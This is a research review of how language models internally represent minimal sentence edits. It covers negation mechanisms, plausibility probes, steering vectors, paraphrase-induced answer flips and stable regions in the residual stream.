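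Some of the similarity within a phenomenon may come from repeated words. One pair changes "Omar respected her" to "Omar respected herself", and another changes "Ronald hates her" to "Ronald hates herself". Their difference vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.6, but both edits replace "her" with "herself".

Subtraction seems to leave some of a sentence's content in the difference. Zhou and colleagues found that the similarity between two differences correlates weakly with how similar the sentences are in meaning, which wouldn't happen if subtraction removed all of the content.

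The differences carried over poorly between languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine similarity between English and Chinese differences for the same group of phenomena was at most 0.05. This was higher than the average for mismatched groups, but in one case by less than 0.0001.

Most of these edits introduce an error but leave the intended meaning intact. The results are therefore about how models represent grammatical mistakes, and may not apply to edits that turn one well-formed sentence into another with a different meaning.

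### Six ways to change a hypothesis

*Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) studied edits that do change meaning. It used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

One premise is "The company hired three new engineers last month", and the hypothesis "The company hired new engineers" follows from it. Six kinds of edit are meant to change that:

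| Edit | Edited hypothesis | Intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The company did not hire new engineers | contradiction |
| Antonymy | The company fired new engineers | contradiction |
| Quantification | The company hired no new engineers | contradiction |
| Abstraction | The company hired new staff | neutral |
| Specification | The company hired new software engineers | neutral |
| Co-hyponymy (another word from the same category) | The company hired new designers | neutral |

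Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 300 pairs for each edit, 1,800 in total. The researchers computed difference vectors at the last input token in four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

The label for abstraction looks wrong, because a company that hires engineers does hire staff. Claude was told to discard any edited hypothesis that still followed from the premise, so it may have made other changes to these sentences. The median length of the abstraction hypotheses rose from 9 to 11 tokens, although replacing one word should add few or none.

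For each kind of edit, Aljaafari and colleagues subtracted the mean from its 300 difference vectors, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first four directions form the edit's subspace. Because the mean was subtracted, the subspace represents how the edit's effect varies between sentences. If every negation moved the hidden state by the same vector, as the linear representation hypothesis would predict in the simplest case, subtracting the mean would leave only zero vectors, and negation would have no subspace.

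The edits' subspaces overlapped a lot. Even at the best layer of the residual stream, the average squared length of projections onto an edit's subspace was only 1.16 to 1.35 times as large for that edit's differences as for other edits' differences. The ratio reached 2.07 for the output of Gemma's feed-forward blocks. Averaged over models and components, abstraction was the most distinctive edit, with a ratio of 2.13, though its sentence pairs are also the most doubtful. Negation had a ratio of only 1.03.

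A classifier could still tell which of six edits had been made from the difference vector's projections onto the subspaces. Its accuracy at the best layer ranged from 84.8% to over 99%, depending on the model and on whether the vectors came from the residual stream, attention or feed-forward blocks. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

This accuracy could partly reflect the labels, since each type of edit always has the same label. When the researchers compared only edits with the same label, accuracy averaged 54% for the three contradictions and 66% for the three neutral edits, against 33% for guessing, so the differences contain information beyond the label. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the 95% accuracy across all six edits, because a classifier that accurate must also be good at telling apart the three edits that share a label. The control test may have used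 less information, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

Surface features may also help the classifier. Negation usually adds two tokens, while antonymy adds none. The antonymy hypotheses are also about half as long as those for quantification. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifier for feed-forward outputs did best at layer 1, which is very early for a model to have computed how two sentences are related. Testing the classifier on edits matched for length would help settle this.

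### Adding an edit's direction to the model

Aljaafari and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They scaled the mean difference for each edit to length 5, 10 or 20 and added it to the residual stream while the model read an unedited pair. They counted an attempt as a success if the model's answer changed to the edit's label. They also subtracted the vector while the model read edited pairs, to try to restore the answer "entailment". The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded at the best layer and vector length.

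| Edit | Phi-3: add / subtract | Qwen2.5-3B: add / subtract | Qwen3-1.7B: add / subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 96 / 28 | 6 / 98 | 56 / 30 |
| Antonymy | 78 / 50 | 100 / 92 | 20 / 48 |
| Quantification | 26 / 6 | 22 / 0 | 42 / 28 |
| Abstraction | 58 / 100 | 20 / 92 | 6 / 22 |
| Specification | 46 / 84 | 96 / 68 | 4 / 64 |
| Co-hyponymy | 16 / 100 | 98 / 54 | 14 / 50 |

The results varied widely with the model and with whether the vector was added or subtracted. Adding the negation vector nearly always worked in Phi-3 and almost never in Qwen2.5-3B, while subtracting it showed the opposite pattern. Neither the mean difference nor the main direction of variation, taken from a singular value decomposition, was reliably better. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, subtracting the main direction reversed every quantification edit, while subtracting the mean difference reversed none.

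Steering didn't work in Gemma, even though its subspaces were the most distinctive. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that clear structure in the representations doesn't guarantee that a single direction can control the output. The steering vectors may also have been too short for Gemma. At the layers where the residual stream's subspaces were most distinctive, the part of a typical difference vector that lay in its own subspace had a length of about 43 in Gemma, compared with 3 to 13 in the other models. The longest steering vector had a length of 20, so it was longer than that part in the three models that responded to steering, but shorter in Gemma.

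A changed answer also doesn't show that the model now represents the edited sentence. The differences come from the position just before the model's answer, so they probably include whatever makes it answer "contradiction". Adding them could change the answer without making the model treat the hypothesis as "The company did not hire new engineers". A follow-up question about whether the company hired anyone would be a better test.

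The researchers found no model in which the direction for one edit affected examples of another edit more when both edits had the same label. The vectors should produce this pattern if they only push towards a label, so the result counts against that idea. However, the researchers averaged the comparison over all layers, including those where steering has little effect, so they could easily have missed the pattern.

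### When one word makes a sentence implausible

Changing a single word can also make an ordinary sentence absurd. In *In Machina N400*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) looked for where this change shows up in the 32 layers of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. They used 1,520 sentences, half with plausible endings ("The baker near the school bakes bread") and half with implausible ones ("The baker near the school bakes sunlight").

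At each layer, a classifier was trained to tell implausible sentences from plausible ones using a single number, the average of all the values in a sentence's hidden states. It did better than chance only from layer 18 to layer 30. At layer 22, where it did best, it gave a random implausible sentence a higher score than a random plausible one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The earlier layers may still contain the information, because averaging thousands of numbers into one discards nearly everything, including any direction whose positive and negative values cancel. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou found that implausible sentences spread over slightly more dimensions than plausible ones in the first six layers. But that difference may only reflect the choice of words, if the implausible endings are more varied.

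In a different model, *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) trained a classifier on the whole hidden state at the last token to separate coherent statements from incoherent ones. Accuracy rose gradually, from 50% at the embedding to 69% at layer 12 and 79% at layer 18. All versions of a statement went into the same set, either training or test, so the classifier couldn't succeed by remembering a similar wording.

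These studies locate a distinction but don't test whether it has the same direction in different sentences. An early test, *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), found that the direction is partly shared. A linear probe for plausibility trained on sentences about a person and an object was less accurate on sentences about two people or animals.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, got better results with averaged difference vectors. The sentences in their pairs differ in how possible an event is. For example, a drink might be chilled with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable). They took the differences at the full stop, averaged them for each pair of categories, and used the resulting directions to classify sentences from three other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions worked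 at least as well as the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. They did worse in smaller models.

The new datasets included pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words, so the direction can't simply represent unusual vocabulary. The result is compatible with the weak evidence for thematic roles in the previous section, because a model could have a consistent direction for whether an event is possible without having one for who did what.

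## What does adding "not" do inside the model?

Adding "not" changes the network's processing in stages. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the words it negates. In the middle layers, attention carries the result to the last token, where the model predicts its answer. Later layers lower the score of the original answer relative to the alternatives. The scores nearly always shift in the right direction, but often not by enough to change the model's answer.

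Researchers have traced negation further through the network than any other minimal edit. The negation vectors in the previous section changed some models' answers but not others', and those results didn't explain why. Two studies from 2026 traced the effect of "not" through the model step by step. Their findings agree on many of the steps but differ on how the model arrives at a new answer.

### Sensitive to "not" but still wrong

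*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models of about 7 billion parameters, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The test used 648 pairs of prompts, built from 162 questions in four wordings each. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should continue with "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should continue with "dog".

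A model answers a negated prompt correctly if it scores "dog" higher than "frog". The models answered only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts correctly, compared with 92% to 97% of the affirmative ones. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the models might seem to ignore "not" altogether.

To check, the researchers also measured sensitivity, which is the share of pairs for which

score(dog | not) − score(frog | not) > score(dog | indeed) − score(frog | indeed)

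Suppose "frog" scores 12 and "dog" scores 6 after the affirmative prompt, and 9 and 8 after the negated one. The "dog" score minus the "frog" score rises from −6 to −1, so the pair counts as sensitive, although "frog" still scores higher. In all six models, more than 95% of pairs were sensitive.

The models were therefore responding to "not" instead of guessing. But sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts even a tiny shift. Part of the shift may also come from "indeed" making "frog" more likely, rather than "not" making it less likely.

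### Suppression and construction

The word "not" can't supply an answer by itself. It should lead to "dog" after "amphibian" but to "solid" after "gas", so the model has to combine it with the word that follows. Zhou and colleagues compare two ways in which a model could do this:

- **Suppression:** the model raises the scores of all animals, then lowers those of amphibians.
- **Construction:** the model first builds a vector for "not an amphibian", and this vector raises the scores of other animals, such as mammals.

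You can't tell from the output alone whether the model lowered one word's score or raised another's. If "frog" and "dog" both start at 5, either subtracting 4 from "frog" or adding 4 to "dog" puts "dog" ahead by 4. The researchers therefore had to examine what the layers add, and they did so mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

### From "not" to the last token

They began at the last token of the negated phrase, such as "amphibian". If attention has copied information about "not" to that token, its hidden state should differ consistently between negated and affirmative prompts. They looked for a single direction that separates the two groups of hidden states, then tested it on prompts they hadn't used to find it. By layer 4, the direction separated the two groups almost perfectly.

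Information about "not" therefore reaches the phrase early, but the model may not yet represent which part of the sentence "not" applies to. Linguists call that part its scope. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, found scope harder to isolate than the negation word. They gave GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B ten solved examples of a task and extracted a vector for the task from the models' internal states. They then inserted the vector while the models processed a new sentence without examples. Among the cases that the models had solved with examples, this worked about 80% to 90% of the time for finding the negation word and at most 50% of the time for finding the scope. However, the scope task often requires copying out several words, which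 is harder whether or not a model understands negation.

To find which layers carry the negation onwards, Zhou and colleagues let the last token of the prompt attend only to itself and to the first token in the sequence, a marker without useful content. They did this in a few layers at a time. These two tokens already receive 64% to 80% of the last token's attention on average, so the restriction should disrupt the model less than removing attention altogether. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they restricted attention around layer 14. Replacing the attention outputs in the middle layers with those from the affirmative prompt also lowered accuracy.

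*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) studied the much smaller GPT-2 Small and also found the most influential heads in the middle, in layers 4 to 6 of 12. Switching these heads off weakened the effect of negation in the researchers' own sentences but slightly strengthened it in a public dataset, so it is unclear what the heads do.

Zhou and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the output of attention at the last token, to see which words it made more likely. These included "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". The researchers used another language model to check the ten most strongly promoted tokens in each of layers 10 to 18, and found at least one token related to the negated meaning in more than 80% of prompts. Among the tokens that attention made least likely, they found some related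 to the original concept in more than 30% of prompts. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14, the layer that mattered most in the attention experiment.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both methods, and that construction plays the larger part. The counts only weakly support that ranking. With 90 tokens to look through, a related word may turn up by chance, and the instructions for the annotating model accepted even "Remaining" as evidence of "not biodegradable". Running the same count on affirmative prompts would provide a baseline. This analysis can also miss suppression. If a head reads less from "amphibian", "frog" gets less support without appearing among the tokens that attention pushes down.

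In the last step, feed-forward blocks in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the negated meaning into particular answers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features that do this. For example, after the prompt "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source:", a feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". But when they checked about 20 prompts by hand, they found such features for only 8, so this step is the least certain.

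### Late attention brings back the old answer

If the middle layers process negation correctly, later layers must be overriding them. In Llama, restricting attention around layer 17 improved accuracy on negated prompts. The researchers attribute this to shortcut attention heads, which link "amphibian" to "frog" even when "not" comes before it.

They then restricted attention at the last token from a chosen layer to the end of the network. With the best starting layer for each model, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. It rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. Accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to its normal level, so the intervention didn't simply make the models' answers more random.

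These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late attention can't be the only problem.

A similar competition appears when a model is told not to mention something. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, switched off attention heads one at a time after such instructions. About 30% of the heads made the forbidden word less likely and 27% made it more likely. The strongest heads of both kinds were in the middle layers.

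*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) found that probes on Llama 3.1 8B detected a concept more strongly after an instruction to avoid it than when the prompt didn't involve it. At the last token, this effect was strongest in the first few layers and then faded, whereas after an ordinary mention the concept stayed detectable in later layers. Avoiding a concept is a different task from understanding a negated statement, but both require the model to process the concept it has to exclude.

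### What is not the capital of Spain?

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) took questions from six benchmarks, each with a particular fact as its answer, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which "Paris" would be an acceptable answer. The final set has 105,048 examples, including questions about images and about fictional families.

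The researchers tested eight models, including the closed models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. For each model, they took only the questions it had answered correctly without negation and counted how often it gave the same answer when the question was negated. The rate ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. It was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Kim, Koo and Lim had already described this behaviour as negation blindness in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*.

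When the models did change their answer, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city in place of Madrid. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been confident in it, or when it was also their most common answer to negated questions of the same type. For example, a model that usually answers "What is not the capital of …?" with "Paris" will tend to be right for Spain and wrong for France.

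These rates may overstate how often models misunderstand negation. Yoon and colleagues filtered out ungrammatical and ambiguous questions but deliberately kept unnatural ones. Hardly anyone would ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat "not" as a typing error and answer "Madrid". This might be especially likely when the model is sure of the answer, which would also fit the effect of confidence.

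### Through the words "the capital of"

Yoon and colleagues traced how information about "not" moves through the model, using examples in which the model had successfully changed its answer. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. They took the part of an attention output that carries information from one group of words to another, and replaced only that part with the corresponding part from the paired question.

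They measured the effect on the gap between the log-probabilities of the new and the original answer:

shift = (gap with "not" − gap after the intervention) / (gap with "not" − gap without "not")

Suppose the gap between "Paris" and "Madrid" is +2 with "not" and −6 without it. An intervention that lowers the gap from +2 to +0.8 produces a shift of 1.2/8, or 15%. A shift of 100% would undo the effect of "not".

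| Route of the information | Layers with the largest effect | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| From "not" to the category words ("the capital of") | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| From the category words to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| From "Spain" to the last token | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| From "not" directly to the last token | – | 1.3% |

Little of the effect of "not" reaches the last token directly. Most of it passes through other words, mainly those that name the kind of answer the question asks for. These category words aren't the only path, since information from various other words in the prompt also had an effect of 21.9% in layers 22 to 25. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a related study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, describes much the same route, in which the models first combine negation with the words for the relation and only then pass it to the last token.

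The effect of "Spain" has a different cause. Further tests showed that the information available at "Spain" hardly changes, but the last token attends less to "Spain". The model therefore uses less of the information it needs to retrieve "Madrid".

### A shared direction for negation

At the last token in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, negation seems to be mostly a general signal that later layers use to find an answer. Yoon and colleagues computed the difference vector at this token for each pair of questions. If the vectors mainly represented particular replacement answers, such as "Paris", they should point in different directions for questions about cities, sports and colours. Instead, they pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean.

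A similar signal may cover other forms of negation. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* (Tariq, Cong and colleagues) found a small set of features in layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". Changing these features reversed the model's logical conclusions. The test sentences used made-up words so that the model couldn't rely on knowledge about the world.

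To test whether Gemma 3 12B uses the shared direction, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the mean difference vector from the hidden state at the last token of negated questions. This brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, with the largest effects around layer 25. They give a direct comparison for layer 24, where the original answer appeared in 41.8% of cases with the subtraction and 4.6% without it. The answer may have failed to return in the remaining cases because later layers can still get information about the negation from earlier words, which the researchers left unchanged.

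Results were much weaker outside the Gemma family. At layer 24 of Qwen3.5-9B, the subtraction raised the share of original answers from 1.1% to 11.6%. At the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it had no effect (19.7% compared with 19.6%), though it had some effect in earlier layers.

It is also unclear how specific the direction is to negation. All the edited questions are unusual, so the vectors may partly represent something like "this is a strange question". Inserting a word such as "really" in the same place would help separate negation from strangeness. A direction for the presence of "not" also doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. Some truth probes fail on negated statements, as a later section describes.

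### How the later layers change the answer

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the attention heads and individual feed-forward neurons that respond to this signal at the last token. They describe three roles:

- **Heads that retrieve the original answer become weaker.** When Gemma successfully changes its answer, the share of attention that head 13 in layer 31 pays to words like "Spain" falls from 36.3% to 8.6%.
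- **Heads that support the category become stronger.** They promote words related to the right kind of answer, such as "colour" and "pigment" for a question about colour.
- **Neurons favour particular alternatives.** They tend to promote the same few candidates within a category, whatever the original answer was.

To test these components, the researchers reset some to the values they have without "not". They also doubled the change that negation causes in the neurons. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of each answer and the shift defined above.

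| Intervention in Gemma 3 12B | Original answer | New answer | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 5 heads back | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| Set 256 neurons back | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| Set both back | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |
| Double the neurons' change | −8.26 | −1.06 | −28.2% |

Setting back randomly chosen heads produced a shift of only 2.1%, and setting back random neurons produced a shift of 0.1%, so the selected components matter. But the three roles are less distinct than described. Doubling the neurons' change made the original answer almost 4,000 times less likely and the new one about 3 times less likely, so the neurons that supposedly promote an alternative help mainly by suppressing the original answer.

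The category heads may also do more than support the category. Removing head 8 in layer 25 made original answers more likely and new ones less likely, so this head helps the model move away from the original answer. If it supported every city equally, removing it should have made both "Madrid" and "Paris" less likely.

Yoon and colleagues contrast this mechanism with how people understand negation. A person who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain can use that knowledge to rule out Madrid when the sentence says "not". Gemma instead retrieves less information about Spain and shifts towards a city it often produces, without reliably ruling that city out when it is the one to exclude.

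The comparison with people is loose because much of the research on human negation uses other tasks. *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) studied phrases such as "not good" and found that the brain's response to "good" after "not" was more like its response to "good" in "really good" than to "bad" in "really bad". *"Not" in the brain and behavior* (Coopmans, Mai and Martin, 2024) explains that people first understand the adjective as if it weren't negated, then shift their interpretation towards the opposite without quite reaching it. Finding a city other than Madrid is a different task because Madrid has no opposite.

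### When the change is too weak

When Gemma fails, the mechanism is active but weaker. The attention of head 13 in layer 31 to words like "Spain" falls from 38.1% to only 17.2%, instead of to 8.6%. In 606 examples where Gemma had repeated its original answer, the researchers strengthened the changes that negation causes. When they blocked what five heads read from words like "Spain", Gemma still gave the same answer in 94.9% of the examples. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons reduced this to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%.

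Yoon and colleagues suggest that a model keeps a confident answer after "not" is added because it supports that answer too strongly for the negation to overcome. This fits their behavioural results, but they couldn't trace the extra support to the heads that retrieve the answer. In three of the four models they examined, these heads didn't clearly contribute more to the original answer when the model failed to handle the negation than when it succeeded. In Gemma 3 4B, they contributed less.

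They nevertheless used the idea to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that "not" already causes in a model's scores and enlarges it until another answer wins clearly enough:

target scores = scores without "not" + β × (scores with "not" − scores without "not")

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 6 without "not". Adding "not" lowers "Madrid" to 9 and raises "Paris" to 7, so "Madrid" still scores higher. ALiT requires the new answer to lead by as much as the original answer did, which is 4 points here. With β = 4, the target is 6 for "Madrid" and 10 for "Paris". If "Paris" had started at 8, the required lead would be 2 and β = 2 would be enough. The correction is therefore larger when the model is more confident. A second part of the training penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

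The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from one benchmark, PopQA. On new PopQA questions, the share of answers that changed when the question was negated rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table compares this training with three standard training methods on the other five benchmarks. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within a category.

| Training | Answer changes | New answer is of the right kind | Diversity |
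|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning on a given alternative | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Making the original answer less likely | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Preferring an alternative to the original (DPO) | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Methods that mainly teach the model to avoid its original answer often produce answers of the wrong kind. Fine-tuning on alternatives keeps the right kind of answer but makes the model rely on the same few answers. ALiT avoids both problems, and average performance on general tests fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

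ALiT doesn't remove the preference for favourite answers, though. In a separate comparison, Gemma changed its answer after ALiT in 67.1% of cases when the original answer wasn't its favourite, but in only 40.2% when it was. Before training, the rates were 53.2% and 34.2%, so ALiT helped in both cases but widened the difference between them. Both rates after ALiT are below the overall figures, so the researchers must have averaged the questions differently.

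### Two accounts of the same question

The two accounts differ on how a model would answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" Zhou and colleagues didn't test this question, so their column assumes that the mechanism they found for other prompts also applies here.

| Stage | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | "not" reaches the end of the negated phrase, "Spain" | "not" reaches the category words, "the capital of" |
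| Middle layers | Attention brings a vector for "not the capital of Spain" to the last token | A general negation signal arrives at the last token |
| Choosing an answer | The vector promotes cities that fit, such as "Barcelona", and "Madrid" loses some support | The model reads less from "Spain", keeps the category "city" and favours a usual choice, such as "Paris" |
| If the answer is still "Madrid" | Late attention has linked "Spain" and "capital" to "Madrid" again | Suppression was too weak, or "Madrid" was the usual choice |

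Differences between the prompts probably explain much of the disagreement. "Not a gas" has an obvious counterpart in "solid", so a model can build a useful vector for it, whereas "not the capital of Spain" covers every other city in the world. The prompts also differ in whether they contain the word to be excluded. "Amphibian" appears in its prompt, but the model has to retrieve "Madrid" from memory, so weakening that retrieval is an effective way to avoid answering "Madrid".

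The two studies' measurements also favour different conclusions. Zhou and colleagues counted prompts in which attention promoted or demoted related words. This method misses suppression that occurs when an attention head takes less information from a word. Yoon and colleagues altered heads and neurons and measured how the probabilities of particular answers changed. Their method detects reduced retrieval, but a gap between the probabilities of two answers doesn't show whether the model has built a broader concept such as "not a gas".

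The choice of models may matter too. Zhou and colleagues studied the mechanism in base models, while Yoon and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions and relied mainly on Gemma. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, the first as a base model and the second with instruction training. Removing the shared direction had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

The two accounts of failures may partly describe the same thing. A head that keeps reading from "Spain" and promotes "Madrid" is a shortcut head in one account and a retrieval head that wasn't weakened enough in the other. But the interventions differ greatly in scale. Zhou and colleagues restricted all attention at the last token in the later layers, while Yoon and colleagues blocked what five heads read from a few words. This may be why the first intervention corrected many errors and the second very few. Running both sets of tests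 on both kinds of prompt in the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the training.

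## When does a change in the representation change the output?

Rewording a prompt almost always changes the hidden state, but many rewordings don't change the model's answer. How far the hidden state moves doesn't reliably predict whether the answer will change, because the outcome also depends on the direction it moves and how close it already was to a point where the prediction switches.

Flips are easy to provoke. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that make other models answer factual questions wrongly. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in the original wording, and counted a failure only if another model judged that the paraphrase had kept the meaning. These are the failure rates on PopQA, a set of short factual questions:

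| Model | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.1% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 60.8% |

Ordinary rewording causes fewer failures. On another set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 34% of paraphrases from the untrained version of the same small model, compared with 55% from the trained version. Some failures may not be due to wording, because a model that gets an obscure question right once may get it wrong on a second try.

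Many of the flips still seem to occur because the model uses its knowledge inconsistently rather than because it lacks the knowledge. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such paraphrases and tested it on eight rewordings of each question. On one dataset, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell slightly, from 38.3% to 35.4%.

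### Every wording leaves a trace

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. "Almost surely" means that a model that starts from random parameters and trains by gradient descent has this property with probability 1. Exceptions exist, for example if someone deliberately gives two words the same embedding.

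The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. The operations in a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and so is this distance. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, just as a curve on paper has no area. It can't be zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the prompts, for instance by making an attention head put nearly all its weight on the first token where they differ. A step of gradient descent can't move a set of parameters that has volume onto a set without volume.

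Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found no two that coincided in any layer. They then wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer, trying tokens one at a time until the states match. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small.

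The result applies to prompts, not to arbitrary vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that many of a transformer's individual operations are not invertible, so an input that corresponds to no text could produce nearly the same output as a real sentence.

Paraphrases never have exactly the same representation, but the theorem sets no minimum distance between them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two of the 100,000 prompts were only 0.001 apart after the first layer. Nikolaou and colleagues correctly argue that when a probe fails, the information is still in the hidden state, but it may be in a form that neither a linear probe nor the model's later layers can use.

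### Flat regions with sharp borders

How much of a difference can the later layers ignore? Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this by moving gradually from one prompt's hidden state to another's, building on an experiment that Heimersheim and Mendel had done with GPT-2. They took the hidden states A and B of two prompts at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced A with

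A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, they measured how far the last token's final hidden state had moved, as a share of its movement at α = 1.

If the output changed in proportion to the representation, moving the representation 30% of the way from one prompt's to another's (α = 0.3) would also move the output 30% of the way. Janiak and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" instead of "very". As α increased for this pair, the output hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. They call the areas where the output hardly moves "stable regions". A change within a region has little effect on the prediction, but a change of the same size that crosses a border can produce a different prediction.

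The regions develop during training. Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The jumps became steeper with training and were steeper in larger models. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

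*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) traced the flat stretches through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattens them a little more and sharpens the border between them. Holding the attention outputs constant while the interpolated state changed made little difference, but doing the same with the feed-forward outputs removed the flat stretches. The feed-forward blocks respond weakly to changes inside a region and strongly near its border. However, some pairs of prompts showed no flat stretches.

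Janiak and colleagues suggest that prompts with similar meanings share a stable region. Their main evidence is that three pairs of similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one in "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines instead of jumps. This is weak evidence for a shared region, because untrained models also give straight lines and have no stable regions. The curves also show movement only as a share of the total, so we can't tell from them whether "mist" and "dust" lead to similar predictions.

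A larger comparison of book passages suggests that the gentler curves come from shared wording rather than shared meaning. The pairs with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token. In one pair, the passages ended in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which have little in common except "the". After a single layer, the hidden state at the last token still depends mostly on that token, so the states in these pairs start out close together whatever the passages mean. A better test would be to interpolate, in the middle layers, between paraphrases that end in different words. The jump also appears after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, though it is less steep.

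### Some directions have more effect than others

A model's response also depends on the direction of the change. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B, researchers gradually rotated the hidden state at the last token of a prompt, keeping the vector's length constant, and measured the effect near the end of the network. They used contrastive directions, computed from the average difference between two sets of 30 matched prompts, such as English text and its Mandarin translation, and random directions, computed from pairs of unrelated prompts. The later layers responded to the contrastive directions at much smaller angles than to the random ones.

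One explanation is that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so a shift in a random direction changes many features slightly. If a model suppressed these small changes as noise, its output would change only when a shift was concentrated on one feature.

This could explain how a paraphrase can move a hidden state far without changing the answer, while a small edit can change the answer. But the experiment didn't include paraphrases, and its three contrasts (natural language, programming language and gender) are much coarser than the difference between "inside" and "outside". How far a hidden state can move before the output changes also seems to depend on where it starts. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that real hidden states are surrounded by a region where small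 moves barely affect the output, and that artificial ones built from the features of a sparse autoencoder lack such a region.

### Do prompts with the same meaning drift apart?

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) argue that language models spread out prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them. They put multiple-choice questions into 12 templates, such as "Please answer the following question:" and "Could you provide a response to the following question:". In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the last-token states for the same question in two templates grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, the vectors for images of the same class mostly moved closer together, then spread out again in the last stage.

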